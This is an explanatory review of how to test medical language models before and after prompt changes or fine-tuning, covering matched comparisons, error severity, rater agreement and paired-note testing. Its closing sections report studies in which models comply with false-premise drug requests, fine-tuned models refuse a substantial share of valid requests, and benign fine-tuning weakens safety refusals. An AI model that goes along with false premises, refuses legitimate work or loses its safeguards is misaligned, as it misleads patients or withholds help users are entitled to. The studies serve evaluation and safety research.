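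The comparison is limited because Agha and Anwar trained each version only once, and most of the recipes differed in more than one respect. They also used MedXpertQA during development, which would normally raise the later versions' scores, yet none of those versions beat the parent. The parent's score may be too high, because Alibaba released the model after the test questions were public and its training data may have included them. Agha and Anwar could clean only their own data, from which they removed 4,015 of 30,058 candidate examples because they overlapped with public medical tests.

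Configurations B, C and D also trained mostly on questions the parent model could already answer, which may have kept their performance close to the parent's. None of these five recipes improved this model on MedXpertQA, but another recipe might.

### Parkinson's disease: a case where fine-tuning helped

*Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* (Shin, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. Each model received a text description of ten measurements per person, including movement scores, a smell test and brain-scan values. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned two small models. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on data from 1,052 people and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on data from 500, the most that Google's platform allowed.

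They tested the models on 122 other people and on 31 who had joined the research programme later, running every case 30 times. The "before" figures come from the best prompt they found for each model. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates. The last two rows count the people whose diagnosis changed between runs.

| | GPT-4o-mini, before → after | Gemini 1.5 Flash, before → after |
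|---|---|---|
| Errors among 122 people | 6 → 1 | 7 → 2 |
| Errors among 31 later participants | 5 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Unstable diagnoses among the 122 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Unstable diagnoses among the 31 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

All the errors were false positives, in which a model labelled a healthy person as having Parkinson's. The evidence therefore comes from only 39 healthy people, 23 in the main test and 16 in the later one.

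Neither model's improvement on the main test is statistically significant, because a net gain of five items is too small for McNemar's test, however the errors before and after fine-tuning overlap. The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is much stronger when the two groups are combined. Its errors fell from 11 to 1 among 153 people, which gives a p value below 0.01, again regardless of overlap. Gemini's errors fell from 10 to 5, which can't reach significance.

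The evidence that fine-tuning made the models more stable is weaker. GPT-4o-mini had three unstable cases across both groups before fine-tuning and none afterwards, but Gemini went from none to two.

GPT-4o-mini got all 31 answers right in the later group, but its true error rate could still be as high as 11%. Shin and colleagues report a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but a bootstrap always produces this interval when the sample contains no errors. They advise caution because the group is so small.

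The comparison changed the prompt as well as the weights. The prompts for both models included solved examples before fine-tuning but none afterwards. Shin and colleagues had also picked the best prompt by its score on the same 122 people, which makes the "before" results look better than they would on new cases. The benefit of fine-tuning on that group may therefore be larger than the table shows.

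The task was fairly easy. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, made three errors in each group using the same ten measurements. Two larger or newer models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made only one error in the main test without fine-tuning. The study also left out people with early signs of the disease, who would be harder to classify. Fine-tuning raised a small model to the level of larger ones on a clear-cut task. Newer models have since replaced both small models.

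### Medical models against their exact parents

Many developers have released medical versions of open general models. The fair test of such a version is a matched comparison with the exact model it was made from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for seven medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their developers had mostly used continued pretraining, which trains a model to predict the next token in a large body of medical text.

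Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately by trying up to 110 combinations of format and solved examples on practice questions, then used the best one on the test. They counted a difference only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical version of a model was better than the original in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest.

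Whether fine-tuning helped depended on the model. BioMistral-7B beat its parent, the model it was fine-tuned from, on 46.2% of the tests and never did significantly worse, though both scored fairly low. BioMedGPT-LM-7B did worse than its parent on 92.3%. When the prompt included solved examples, OpenBioLLM-70B beat its parent on 30.8% of the tests and did worse on none. Without the examples, it did better on 7.7% and worse on 23.1%.

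Some of the losses may have come from how the models presented their answers. The figures above come from free responses, which a program marked wrong if they were ambiguous. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to output only an option letter, the share of comparisons in which the medical version was worse fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while the share in which it was better barely changed, at 11.2%. Medical training seems to have damaged some models' ability to give a readable answer more than their ability to pick the right one, but it rarely helped under either method.

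An extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered ten medical models and added questions about clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models did better than their base models in 26.7% of comparisons and worse in 56.7%. They also did not consistently outperform their base models after the researchers fine-tuned both on the task.

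These models were based on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, which have long been superseded. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) tested three somewhat newer pairs on medical exams and on 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. The models answered each health question without a document, with one that supported the right answer, and with one that supported the wrong answer. Each cell shows the parent model's accuracy, then its medical version's.

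| Parent model | MedMCQA | MedQA | Question alone | Correct document | Misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 → 34.9 | 39.6 → 37.4 | 38.3 → 33.8 | 28.6 → 48.3 | 26.0 → 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 → 57.1 | 64.5 → 61.8 | 83.3 → 83.8 | 76.7 → 87.6 | 54.7 → 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0 → 57.8 | 60.3 → 63.0 | 77.9 → 82.4 | 70.0 → 91.1 | 37.8 → 60.8 |

Two of the three medical versions scored lower on the exams than the models they were fine-tuned from. But all three made much better use of a correct document, gaining 11 to 21 points. An exam that tests only memorised knowledge would not measure this benefit, which matters to a hospital whose assistant looks things up in guidelines.

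The health-question results are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Zhang and colleagues paired 81 questions with 920 sets of documents and treated each pairing as a separate item, although many share a question. The correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter model in every condition.

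### Why unmatched comparisons mislead

In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, reviewers compared an 8-billion-parameter medical model with GPT-4o on extracting clinical information. They preferred the medical model for factual accuracy in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. This result may help a hospital choose between the two, but it can't show what medical training contributed. The models also differ in developer, size, design and general training, so the medical model might have beaten GPT-4o even before its medical training.

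Unmatched comparisons can also make fine-tuning look harmful. Agha and Anwar's five versions of one parent model differed by as much as 15.3 points on MedXpertQA. Someone who compared configuration A with a different general model could conclude that medical training severely harms performance, while comparing configuration D with that same model would suggest that the training makes little difference.

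Two models from the same family aren't always a matched before-and-after pair. In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a medical and a general model to edit 70 hospital admission notes without changing any clinical facts. Both models came from Llama 3 8B, but each was then trained separately, so neither is the "before" version of the other. With a fixed output format, the medical model typically kept 42.9% of the numbers in a note and the general one 33.3%. Medical training may have raised that share, or the general model's own training may have lowered it. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) gives a similar warning about its Llama and Qwen models, which share a design but began from different checkpoints.

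Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can still mislead if the prompt suits only one version. When Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted only significant differences as wins, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons with no solved examples in the prompt. When they chose the prompt for the medical model alone and counted any higher score as a win, that share rose to 70.5%.

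### Task, size and training data

The Parkinson's and MedXpertQA results suggest that fine-tuning helps more on narrow tasks, which ask the same thing about every item, than on broad tests of knowledge. Shin and colleagues' models chose between two answers, and *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering over full-text biomedical research* (Tao, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used 16 fixed questions about each paper on HIV drug resistance. Training examples for a narrow task can closely resemble the cases the model will be given later, which is much harder to arrange for a test that covers all of medicine.

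This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, amounts of data and training methods. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same parent model, one for a narrow task and one for a broad task, with similar amounts of data.

Earlier results on narrow tasks are mixed. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, a systematic review, describes a small clinical model that beat the much larger GPT-3 after fine-tuning on specific tasks. But Zhang, Talukdar and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Prompt Engineering and Fine-Tuning Strategies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the original Llama 7B to find patients with metastatic cancer from their discharge summaries. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, against 0.94 for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. Both comparisons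 are between different models, so Llama's poor score doesn't show that fine-tuning harmed it.

Small models may have more to gain from fine-tuning because they start from a lower level, but this hasn't been established. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, so their study doesn't compare small models with large ones. Jeong and colleagues tested OpenBioLLM in two sizes. When the prompt contained solved examples, only the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, improved significantly on the model it was fine-tuned from. OpenBioLLM's developers haven't disclosed its training data, so the two versions may differ in training data as well as size.

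Comparing configurations B and C comes closest to a direct test of the effect of training data, because they used the same two kinds of material in different proportions. Their accuracy on MedXpertQA differed by only 0.3 points. Repeating some sources several times may have caused configuration A's collapse, but a comparison with configuration E can't confirm this, because E both avoided the repetition and used different traces. Agha and Anwar recommend changing only the weighting or only the trace length, with several training runs for each setting.

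It is still unclear whether the same training data can help one model family and harm another. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on cases from the same group of patients, and both models made fewer errors on the main test, but GPT-4o-mini had twice as many training cases.

The strongest hint of opposite effects comes from the two larger medical models in the *HealthContradict* table, both from the Meditron3 series. With a misleading document, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B was 23 points more accurate than its parent, while the one based on Qwen2.5 7B was 13 points less accurate than its parent. These changes differ by 36 points. Even if the 920 items counted as only 81 independent ones, the standard error of that difference would be about 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

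However, the study doesn't establish that the two versions had the same training data. The Llama parent had also already learned to follow instructions, while the Qwen parent had not. A difference in training data or this difference between the parents could have produced the opposite results.

*Fully Open Meditron* (2026) avoids the first problem by fine-tuning models from the Apertus, OLMo, EuroLLM and Gemma families on the same medical corpus. It tested each model against its unmodified parent, using the same prompts and decoding settings. Subtracting one family's change from another's, as in the radiology example, gives a direct estimate of how differently the same data affect the two families.

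## Which errors appear and which disappear after a change?

Accuracy gives every wrong answer the same weight, whether the mistake is a clumsy phrase or the wrong cancer drug. To tell whether a new prompt or fine-tuning has made a model more dangerous, testers need to classify its errors as well as count them.

In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) built such a classification and applied it to a prompt change. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who recommend treatment based on genetic changes in a patient's tumour. Its reports are too technical for most patients, so the team at Essen University Hospital tested whether open models could draft versions in plain German.

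### Type, source and severity

Raters record the type, source and severity of each error. An internal error concerns the patient's own report, and an external one concerns general medical knowledge.

| Type | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Contradicts the report, such as a wrong diagnosis | Contradicts medical knowledge, such as a wrong definition of a biomarker |
| Omission | Leaves out a relevant detail about the patient | Leaves out background that a lay reader needs |
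| Noise | Includes redundant details from the report | Adds unrelated medical information |

Language errors, the fourth type, are faults of grammar or phrasing that leave the facts intact.

Recording the source keeps graders from counting every added explanation as an error. A text for patients has to explain things that the original report leaves unexplained, but many existing schemes would mark any such addition as a hallucination. Pakull and colleagues count an explanation as an error only if it is wrong, unnecessary or misleading.

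A minor error has no safety implications. A major error distorts key facts or makes the text much harder to understand, but is unlikely to cause direct harm. A critical error could harm the patient, for example by giving a wrong therapy instruction. One critical error makes the whole text unacceptable for clinical use.

Raters need these definitions before they start; otherwise they could decide what counts as critical after noticing which version made which mistakes. Seven cancer and blood specialists learned the scheme in an online session and practised on five texts outside the test. They didn't know which prompt had produced a text, and each saw a given case only once, so nobody compared the two versions side by side.

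### Measuring agreement between raters

If two specialists often disagree about which errors are critical, a change in the number of critical errors may reflect who did the grading. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Eroğlu and Eroğlu (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, used it in a test on abnormal cervical screening results. Two gynaecologists graded 1,080 model answers as exactly right, safe but imperfect, or unsafe, and gave the same grade to 960 of them, or 88.9%. Most answers were graded exactly right, so two people grading at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.889 − 0.517) / (1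 − 0.517), or 0.77.

In 92 of the 120 disagreements, the raters differed only over whether an answer was exactly right or safe but imperfect. In the other 28, they disagreed about whether the answer was unsafe, and kappa for that decision alone would be about 0.90. A weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements between neighbouring grades less, was 0.84.

High agreement doesn't show that the grades were right. Eroğlu and Eroğlu wrote the answer key themselves, so they could have shared the same mistakes. When they disagreed, the final grade matched the first rater's in 116 of 120 cases. They also settled the boundary between minor and major deviations while grading, without a written manual.

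Written definitions can make severity grades more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade how much it matters when a medical note leaves out a particular fact. Two models reached a kappa of 0.18 without a written guide, and two others reached 0.66 with one. Part of the gain may come from differences in the models and items. An independent clinician who later applied the same guide matched the existing grade for 9 of 12 findings and was one grade away on the other three.

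Pakull and colleagues chose a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, because their raters found no error in most paragraphs. Kappa can be low in such data even when raters agree on nearly everything, because most of that agreement is counted as chance. If both raters flag a share π of the paragraphs, chance agreement is π² + (1 − π)² under kappa and 2π(1 − π) under AC1. The specialists flagged 16%, so chance agreement is about 73% under kappa and 27% under AC1.

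The choice of agreement statistic makes a large difference here. For errors of any kind, AC1 was 0.72. If that figure refers to paragraphs, as the design suggests, the raters agreed on about 80% of them, and kappa would be only about 0.25. Of every 100 paragraphs, both raters would have flagged about 6, only one rater would have flagged about 20, and neither would have flagged about 74. AC1 was 0.94 for critical errors, but these were even rarer, so the figure mostly reflects agreement that paragraphs had none. Testers should also publish how many errors both raters found.

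### Better scores, more critical errors

Pakull and colleagues ran eight open models with two prompts. One contained only instructions, and the other added an expert-written example for each section the model had to write. The software enforced a fixed format for both.

The example improved most of the automatic scores. With all eight models, the texts shared more words with an oncologist's version, came closer to it in meaning and scored better on a readability formula. A separate measure of complexity showed no consistent improvement. One oncologist wrote all the reference texts, so some of these gains may only show that the models were imitating that oncologist's style.

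The specialists then graded 25 cases under both prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model that had the best automatic scores. Two specialists rated each text. The table sums their error reports, so an error that both noticed counts twice. It also includes some counts worked out from the published totals.

| | Instructions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a critical error | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
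| All errors | 108 | 145 |
| Language errors | 40 | 33 |
| Other internal errors | 60 | 71 |
| Other external errors | 8 | 41 |

Language errors were the most common type without the examples, at 37% of the total, while factual errors were the most common with them, at 48%. This shift affects how drafts are checked, because a clinician can spot clumsy grammar by reading the draft but has to compare it with the original report to find a wrong fact.

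Much of the increase in critical errors came from the model copying material from the examples. In one case, the tumour board had recommended considering a patient for a clinical trial. The model left this out and recommended olaparib, a drug that appeared in the example but not in the patient's report. The specialists recorded 18 errors of this kind across six texts.

The rise from 5 to 10 texts was not statistically significant, and a net increase of five cannot be significant in McNemar's test. Still, the model could hardly have found the copied drugs and trials in the patients' reports, so they are strong evidence that the examples caused some errors. The specialists graded only one model, so we don't know whether others would copy as much.

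The count also depends on the rule for combining raters. Pakull and colleagues averaged the two raters' error counts for each text. With the examples, the median was 0.5 critical errors, so at least one specialist found a critical error in 13 or more of the 25 texts. The published figure of 10 therefore seems to be based on a stricter rule.

Their weighted error score gives a minor error 1 point, a major one 2 and a critical one 3, so three awkward phrases count as much as one dangerous instruction. A hospital that uses such a score should also report critical errors separately.

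### Omissions and automatic graders

Grading by specialists is slow, so developers often ask a second language model to find errors. In earlier work, Pakull and colleagues found that such a grader couldn't reliably tell safe simplifications from factual errors. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI evaluation company, found a more specific weakness.

One study tested graders on notes like those AI scribes write from recorded consultations. The researchers took notes that matched their transcripts and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering one fact. Eight grader designs then scored both versions against the transcript. Depending on the design, the flawed copy got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact. When a fact was missing, it got the lower score in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

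Automatic graders detect invented findings better than omissions, which could distort a before-and-after test. If a new prompt made a model more cautious, so that it invented fewer findings but left out more real ones, the grader would detect most of the improvement and little of the harm. In three published audits of AI scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, so the undetected harm could be large.

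Changing the grader's wording or taking a vote among several runs didn't solve the problem. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, so people still need to check for missing facts.

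### Precision and recall

Many tasks ask a model to find something in a text, such as a complication in a patient's record. Two measures keep false positives and false negatives apart:

precision = correct findings / everything the model reported

recall = correct findings / everything it should have found

Tao and colleagues measured which errors appeared and which disappeared when they tried to improve language models' answers to 16 questions about papers on HIV drug resistance. They compared fine-tuning on 250 papers with worked answers to a prompt with if-then rules for each question, using GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all now old. They tested both methods on 150 other papers.

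With three models and 16 questions, there were 48 comparisons for each method.

| Change | Precision improved | Recall improved |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 34 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Rules in the prompt | 13 of 48 | 35 of 48 |

Fine-tuning mostly made the models' positive answers more reliable, while the rules mostly helped them miss fewer answers. For example, one paper stated that a type of treatment failure occurred in "14/112" patients, and the models were asked how many people's samples had been sequenced. The right answer was 14. The fine-tuned models answered "not reported" because the passage didn't mention sequencing. With the rules, the models answered 112, the total number of patients.

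The p values for this contrast (0.001 for fine-tuning and 0.0001 for the rules) overstate the certainty because they assume the 48 comparisons are independent, although the same questions and papers recur for every model. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, fine-tuning significantly raised GPT-4o-mini's average recall, by 11%.

Accuracy can hide a large shift from one kind of error to the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, one question asked which classes of drug the patients had taken before sequencing. Of the 150 papers, 67 gave this information and 83 didn't. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

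| | Original | Fine-tuned | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of 67 papers with an answer | 57 | 37 | 47 |
| Correct, of 83 papers without one | 20 | 72 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 51% | 73% | 78% |
| Recall | 85% | 55% | 70% |

The original model named drug classes for 63 papers that didn't report any. Fine-tuning cut these false positives to 11 and raised accuracy by 21 points, but it also increased the number of papers whose drug classes the model missed from 10 to 30. The rules also lowered recall on this question, so the effect on a particular question can't be predicted from the overall pattern.

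A single prompt change had the opposite effect in a German stroke registry, where the model missed fewer correct labels but added more wrong ones. In *Decoding Complications*, Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, since superseded, to label complications and other events in doctors' free-text entries. They then added rules for drawing clinical conclusions and a list of abbreviations to the prompt. On 1,000 entries with 1,787 correct labels, recall rose from 83.3% to 92.9% and precision fell from 95.3% to 91.9%.

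The model missed about 127 labels instead of 298, and it assigned about 146 wrong ones instead of 73. It therefore found more than two additional correct labels for each additional wrong one. A registry that wants to avoid overlooking complications would probably accept this, but one that uses the labels to compare hospitals might not.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Asperger and colleagues refined the prompt on the same 1,000 entries. The doctor who created the reference labels could also see suggestions from GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same family. This may have made GPT-5.4 look more accurate under both prompts.

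How a change affects false positives and false negatives may also depend on the model. In the dental-guideline test, DeepSeek produced fewer false positives and Gemini produced more false negatives when the prompt included a professional role, though both shifts could be due to chance.

### Counting unsafe answers

Precision and recall weight every missed finding equally. Eroğlu and Eroğlu instead made unsafe answers their main measure. They invented 60 cases and ran each three times per prompt on three models, all since superseded. The plain prompt contained only the case. The longer prompt also named the relevant US guideline, told the model to follow the guideline's risk-based approach and asked for a structured answer.

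Each cell shows the number of answers out of 180, with the plain prompt first.

| Model | Exactly right | Safe but imperfect | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 156 → 177 | 16 → 3 | 8 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 104 → 169 | 40 → 9 | 36 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68 → 98 | 38 → 37 | 74 → 45 |

The longer prompt reduced unsafe answers in all three models. DeepSeek's answers became safer in 13 cases but less safe in four, while the other two models' answers didn't become less safe in any case. The published totals don't show which four cases got worse, and some of the shifts may be run-to-run variation.

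Each kind of unsafe error also became less common. Answers that delayed or left out a necessary examination or treatment fell from 48 to 17, and answers that recommended unnecessary procedures fell from 15 to none. Answers that misread the type of papillomavirus fell only from 29 to 19, so their share of all unsafe errors rose from 25% to 40%. Any before-and-after comparison therefore needs error counts, because someone who saw only the percentages could think that the new prompt had created a problem with virus types.

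In a smaller experiment, Eroğlu and Eroğlu gave each model a checklist after it had answered and asked it to correct itself. They looked for safe answers that became unsafe and found none. The checklist led to corrections in 3 of Gemini's 36 answers and 6 of DeepSeek's 36. But the experiment used only 12 cases, so it could have missed this harm even if the checklist turned safe answers unsafe in up to about a quarter of such cases.

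An overall drop in dangerous errors can also hide an increase for one group of patients. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two models, both now superseded, on the records of 160 patients with low back pain. The models first received only the patient's main complaint and then a 33-item questionnaire. This change gave the models more medical information, so it doesn't show the effect of wording alone.

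Ma and colleagues counted errors that could delay the treatment of four dangerous conditions, with 20 patients each.

| Condition | DeepSeek V3.2 | ChatGPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal fracture from osteoporosis | 7 → 2 | 12 → 0 |
| Cancer that has spread to the spine | 14 → 9 | 16 → 6 |
| Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 11 → 9 | 9 → 8 |
| Spinal infection | 6 → 8 | 11 → 2 |
| Total | 38 → 28 | 48 → 16 |

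DeepSeek made ten fewer dangerous errors overall but two more among the 20 patients with spinal infections. That increase could easily be chance, particularly as Ma and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but we still can't assume that the overall improvement applied to these patients.

DeepSeek's correct diagnoses of spinal infection rose from 9 to 13 out of 20, which leaves seven wrong diagnoses, yet the reported number of dangerous errors is eight. Either the safety raters counted a correctly diagnosed case, or one of the figures is wrong.

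### Transition tables

A transition table shows each item's category before and after the change. It extends the two-by-two table of lost and gained items by also grouping wrong answers by severity.

Suppose a hospital also uses a model to draft discharge instructions. Clinicians grade 200 drafts before and after a prompt change, using definitions they agreed on in advance and without knowing which prompt produced each draft.

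| | Correct after | Minor error after | Critical error after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 150 | 4 | 6 | 160 |
| Minor error before | 8 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| Critical error before | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total after | 160 | 20 | 20 | 200 |

Accuracy was 80% before and after the change. Ten drafts went from correct to wrong and ten from wrong to correct, so McNemar's test on accuracy gives a p value of 1. But the number of drafts with a critical error rose from 10 to 20.

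Of the 14 new critical errors in the table, six are in drafts that were correct before the change, and eight are in drafts that already had a minor error. Counting only the drafts that changed from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct would leave out those eight, because they were wrong both times. Four drafts lost their critical error. McNemar's test comparing the 14 new critical errors with the four that disappeared gives a p value of about 0.03.

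The clinicians should read all 14 drafts. If most of them contain the same mistake, such as a missing warning about blood thinners, the hospital may be able to correct the prompt. If the drafts don't share a mistake, the hospital could run both prompts again to see how many of the changes come from random variation.

A long draft can contain several errors, so this table categorizes each draft by its most serious one. For error types, it is simpler to make a separate two-by-two table for each type, showing whether each draft contained that type of error before and after the change. These tables can record both changes when a draft gains a factual error and loses a language error.

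### Pairing each faulty note with a correct one

A model can appear to find more errors after a change simply because it reports errors more often. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, use pairs of clinical notes to detect this. Both notes in a pair describe the same patient and differ by one sentence, which contains a medical error in one note and is correct in the other. The model judges each note without seeing the other.

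| Faulty note | Correct note | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | Both right |
| Flagged | Flagged | Tends to raise the alarm |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Tends to see no error |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Both wrong |

The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in the first row. Tossing a coin for each note would give 25%. A program that flags every note would get no pairs right, but its recall would be 100% and its precision 50%, giving an F1 score of 0.67, which looks respectable.

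Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open models on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese, using two prompts with two decoding settings each. Each pair of notes had one faulty note and one correct one. Thirteen of the models averaged under 25% of pairs with both notes judged correctly. The smallest Gemma 3 model flagged 94% of the faulty notes but also 93% of the correct ones, and judged both notes correctly in under 5% of pairs. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest rates of judging both notes correctly.

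The models often found the relevant sentence but misjudged it. On the same test set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair, it usually cited the sentence that contained the error in the faulty note. In 38% of these pairs, it also cited the corrected sentence in the other note. A grader that checks only whether the model cites the right sentence would overstate the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 faulty notes and 40 of their 100 correct counterparts. After a prompt change, it flags 80 and 60. Recall rises from 60% to 80%, and F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.67. But if the model's judgments of the two notes in a pair are independent, the both-correct rate falls from 36% to 32%. The new prompt makes the model flag more notes of both kinds without making it better at telling them apart.

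Prompts can also make a model flag fewer notes. In one prompt, Zhang and Beheshti told the models to choose "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous. Seven of the 15 models went from flagging most notes to clearing most of them on at least one test set. This could suit a hospital that receives too many false alarms, but the models would also miss more real errors.

Pairs can also reveal a real improvement. The general model Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 79% of the correct ones. For its medical counterpart, MedGemma 27B, the rates were 61% and 44%. MedGemma missed more errors but was better at distinguishing faulty notes from correct ones. It classified both notes in a pair correctly 23% of the time, compared with 10% for Gemma, though this was still slightly below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each note.

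OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti ran on one English test set for comparison, did best. It got both notes right in 42% of pairs, compared with 24% for the best open model on that set. They didn't test larger or newer proprietary models, which may do considerably better.

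## Can a change alter behaviour that the test does not cover?

The invented triage test asks the assistant to give each of 1,000 messages one of two labels. It includes no requests that the assistant should refuse, and no nurse disputes the assistant's answers. Fine-tuning could leave all 1,000 labels unchanged and still make the assistant more likely to write dangerous instructions, or to back down when a nurse wrongly insists that a patient can wait. Adding more messages of the same kind wouldn't help, because they wouldn't test either behaviour.

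To detect such changes, a tester runs a second set of items, from outside the task, on both the old and the new configuration. The calculations stay the same. If the items are requests that the model should refuse, a lost item is one that it refused before the change and fulfils afterwards. The set should also include requests that the model should fulfil, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Zhang and Beheshti paired every faulty note with a correct one for the same reason.

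### Illogical drug requests

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five language models to write letters warning people that a brand-name drug has new side effects and telling them to take the generic version instead. The letters rest on a false premise, because both names refer to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. All five models had matched such names almost perfectly in an earlier test, so a test of their knowledge would have revealed no problem.

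Chen and colleagues chose 50 drugs, from very common to rare, and set the temperature to zero. They tried the plain request first, then added permission to refuse, a reminder to recall how the two names are related, or both. The table shows how many of the 50 letters each model wrote.

| Model | Plain request | Permission to refuse | Permission and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 18 | at most 3 |
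| GPT-4o | 50 | 19 | at most 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | fewer than 50 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29 | about the same | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47 | about the same | at most 17 |

With permission alone, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each declined more than 30 of the requests for letters, but the Llama models changed little. A hospital that tested this edit on GPT-4 and then used it with Llama 3 70B would still get most of the false letters. The effect of the reminder alone is less clear. Chen and colleagues report in their results that it helped GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B most, but in their discussion they describe its effect on the smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, as limited.

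The refusals also differed in quality. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each explained in 47 cases that the two names mean the same drug, while Llama 3 8B refused 33 requests without giving the correct reason. A patient who gets a bare refusal may go on believing that the drugs are different. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the responses into four categories, according to whether the model refused and whether it explained the flaw. They compared the prompts with Bowker's test, which extends McNemar's test to a transition table with more than two categories:

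B = sum of (nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)² / (nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ) over all pairs of categories i and j

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of items that moved from category i to category j.

A reminder works only if the person writing the prompt knows which fact the model will need. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples. Each example paired a plain request with the response a GPT model gave when the prompt contained both additions, so the small models could learn to refuse without them.

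They then tested both models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and it gave the correct reason in 79 cases. Llama 3 8B's refusals rose from 30 to 99, and it gave the correct reason in 70. The results were similar for singers, writers and places with two names.

To check whether the fine-tuned models refused valid requests, Chen and colleagues wrote 20 reasonable ones, some based on real drug recalls and government announcements. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but refusing 5 or 8 of 20 valid requests would be a serious fault in a hospital assistant. The set is also so small that the true refusal rates could be from 9% to 49% for GPT-4o-mini and from 19% to 64% for Llama. Both models scored almost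 the same as before fine-tuning on ten standard tests of general and medical ability, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the illogical requests, and people graded the valid ones. Claude agreed with the human reviewers on 49 of 50 responses, but all 50 came from GPT-4o-mini, so Claude's accuracy in grading the Llama responses is less certain. Newer versions have since replaced all five models.

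### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Chen and colleagues' training made models refuse more often, but other training can make them refuse less often, even if it has nothing to do with refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the worst rating.

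| Model | Alpaca, before → after | Dolly, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 → 31.8 | 4.5 → 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 → 16.1 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

One pass through the data was enough to cause these losses. The "before" figures differ slightly between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models less safe, so two teams could fine-tune on the same data and end up with different risks.

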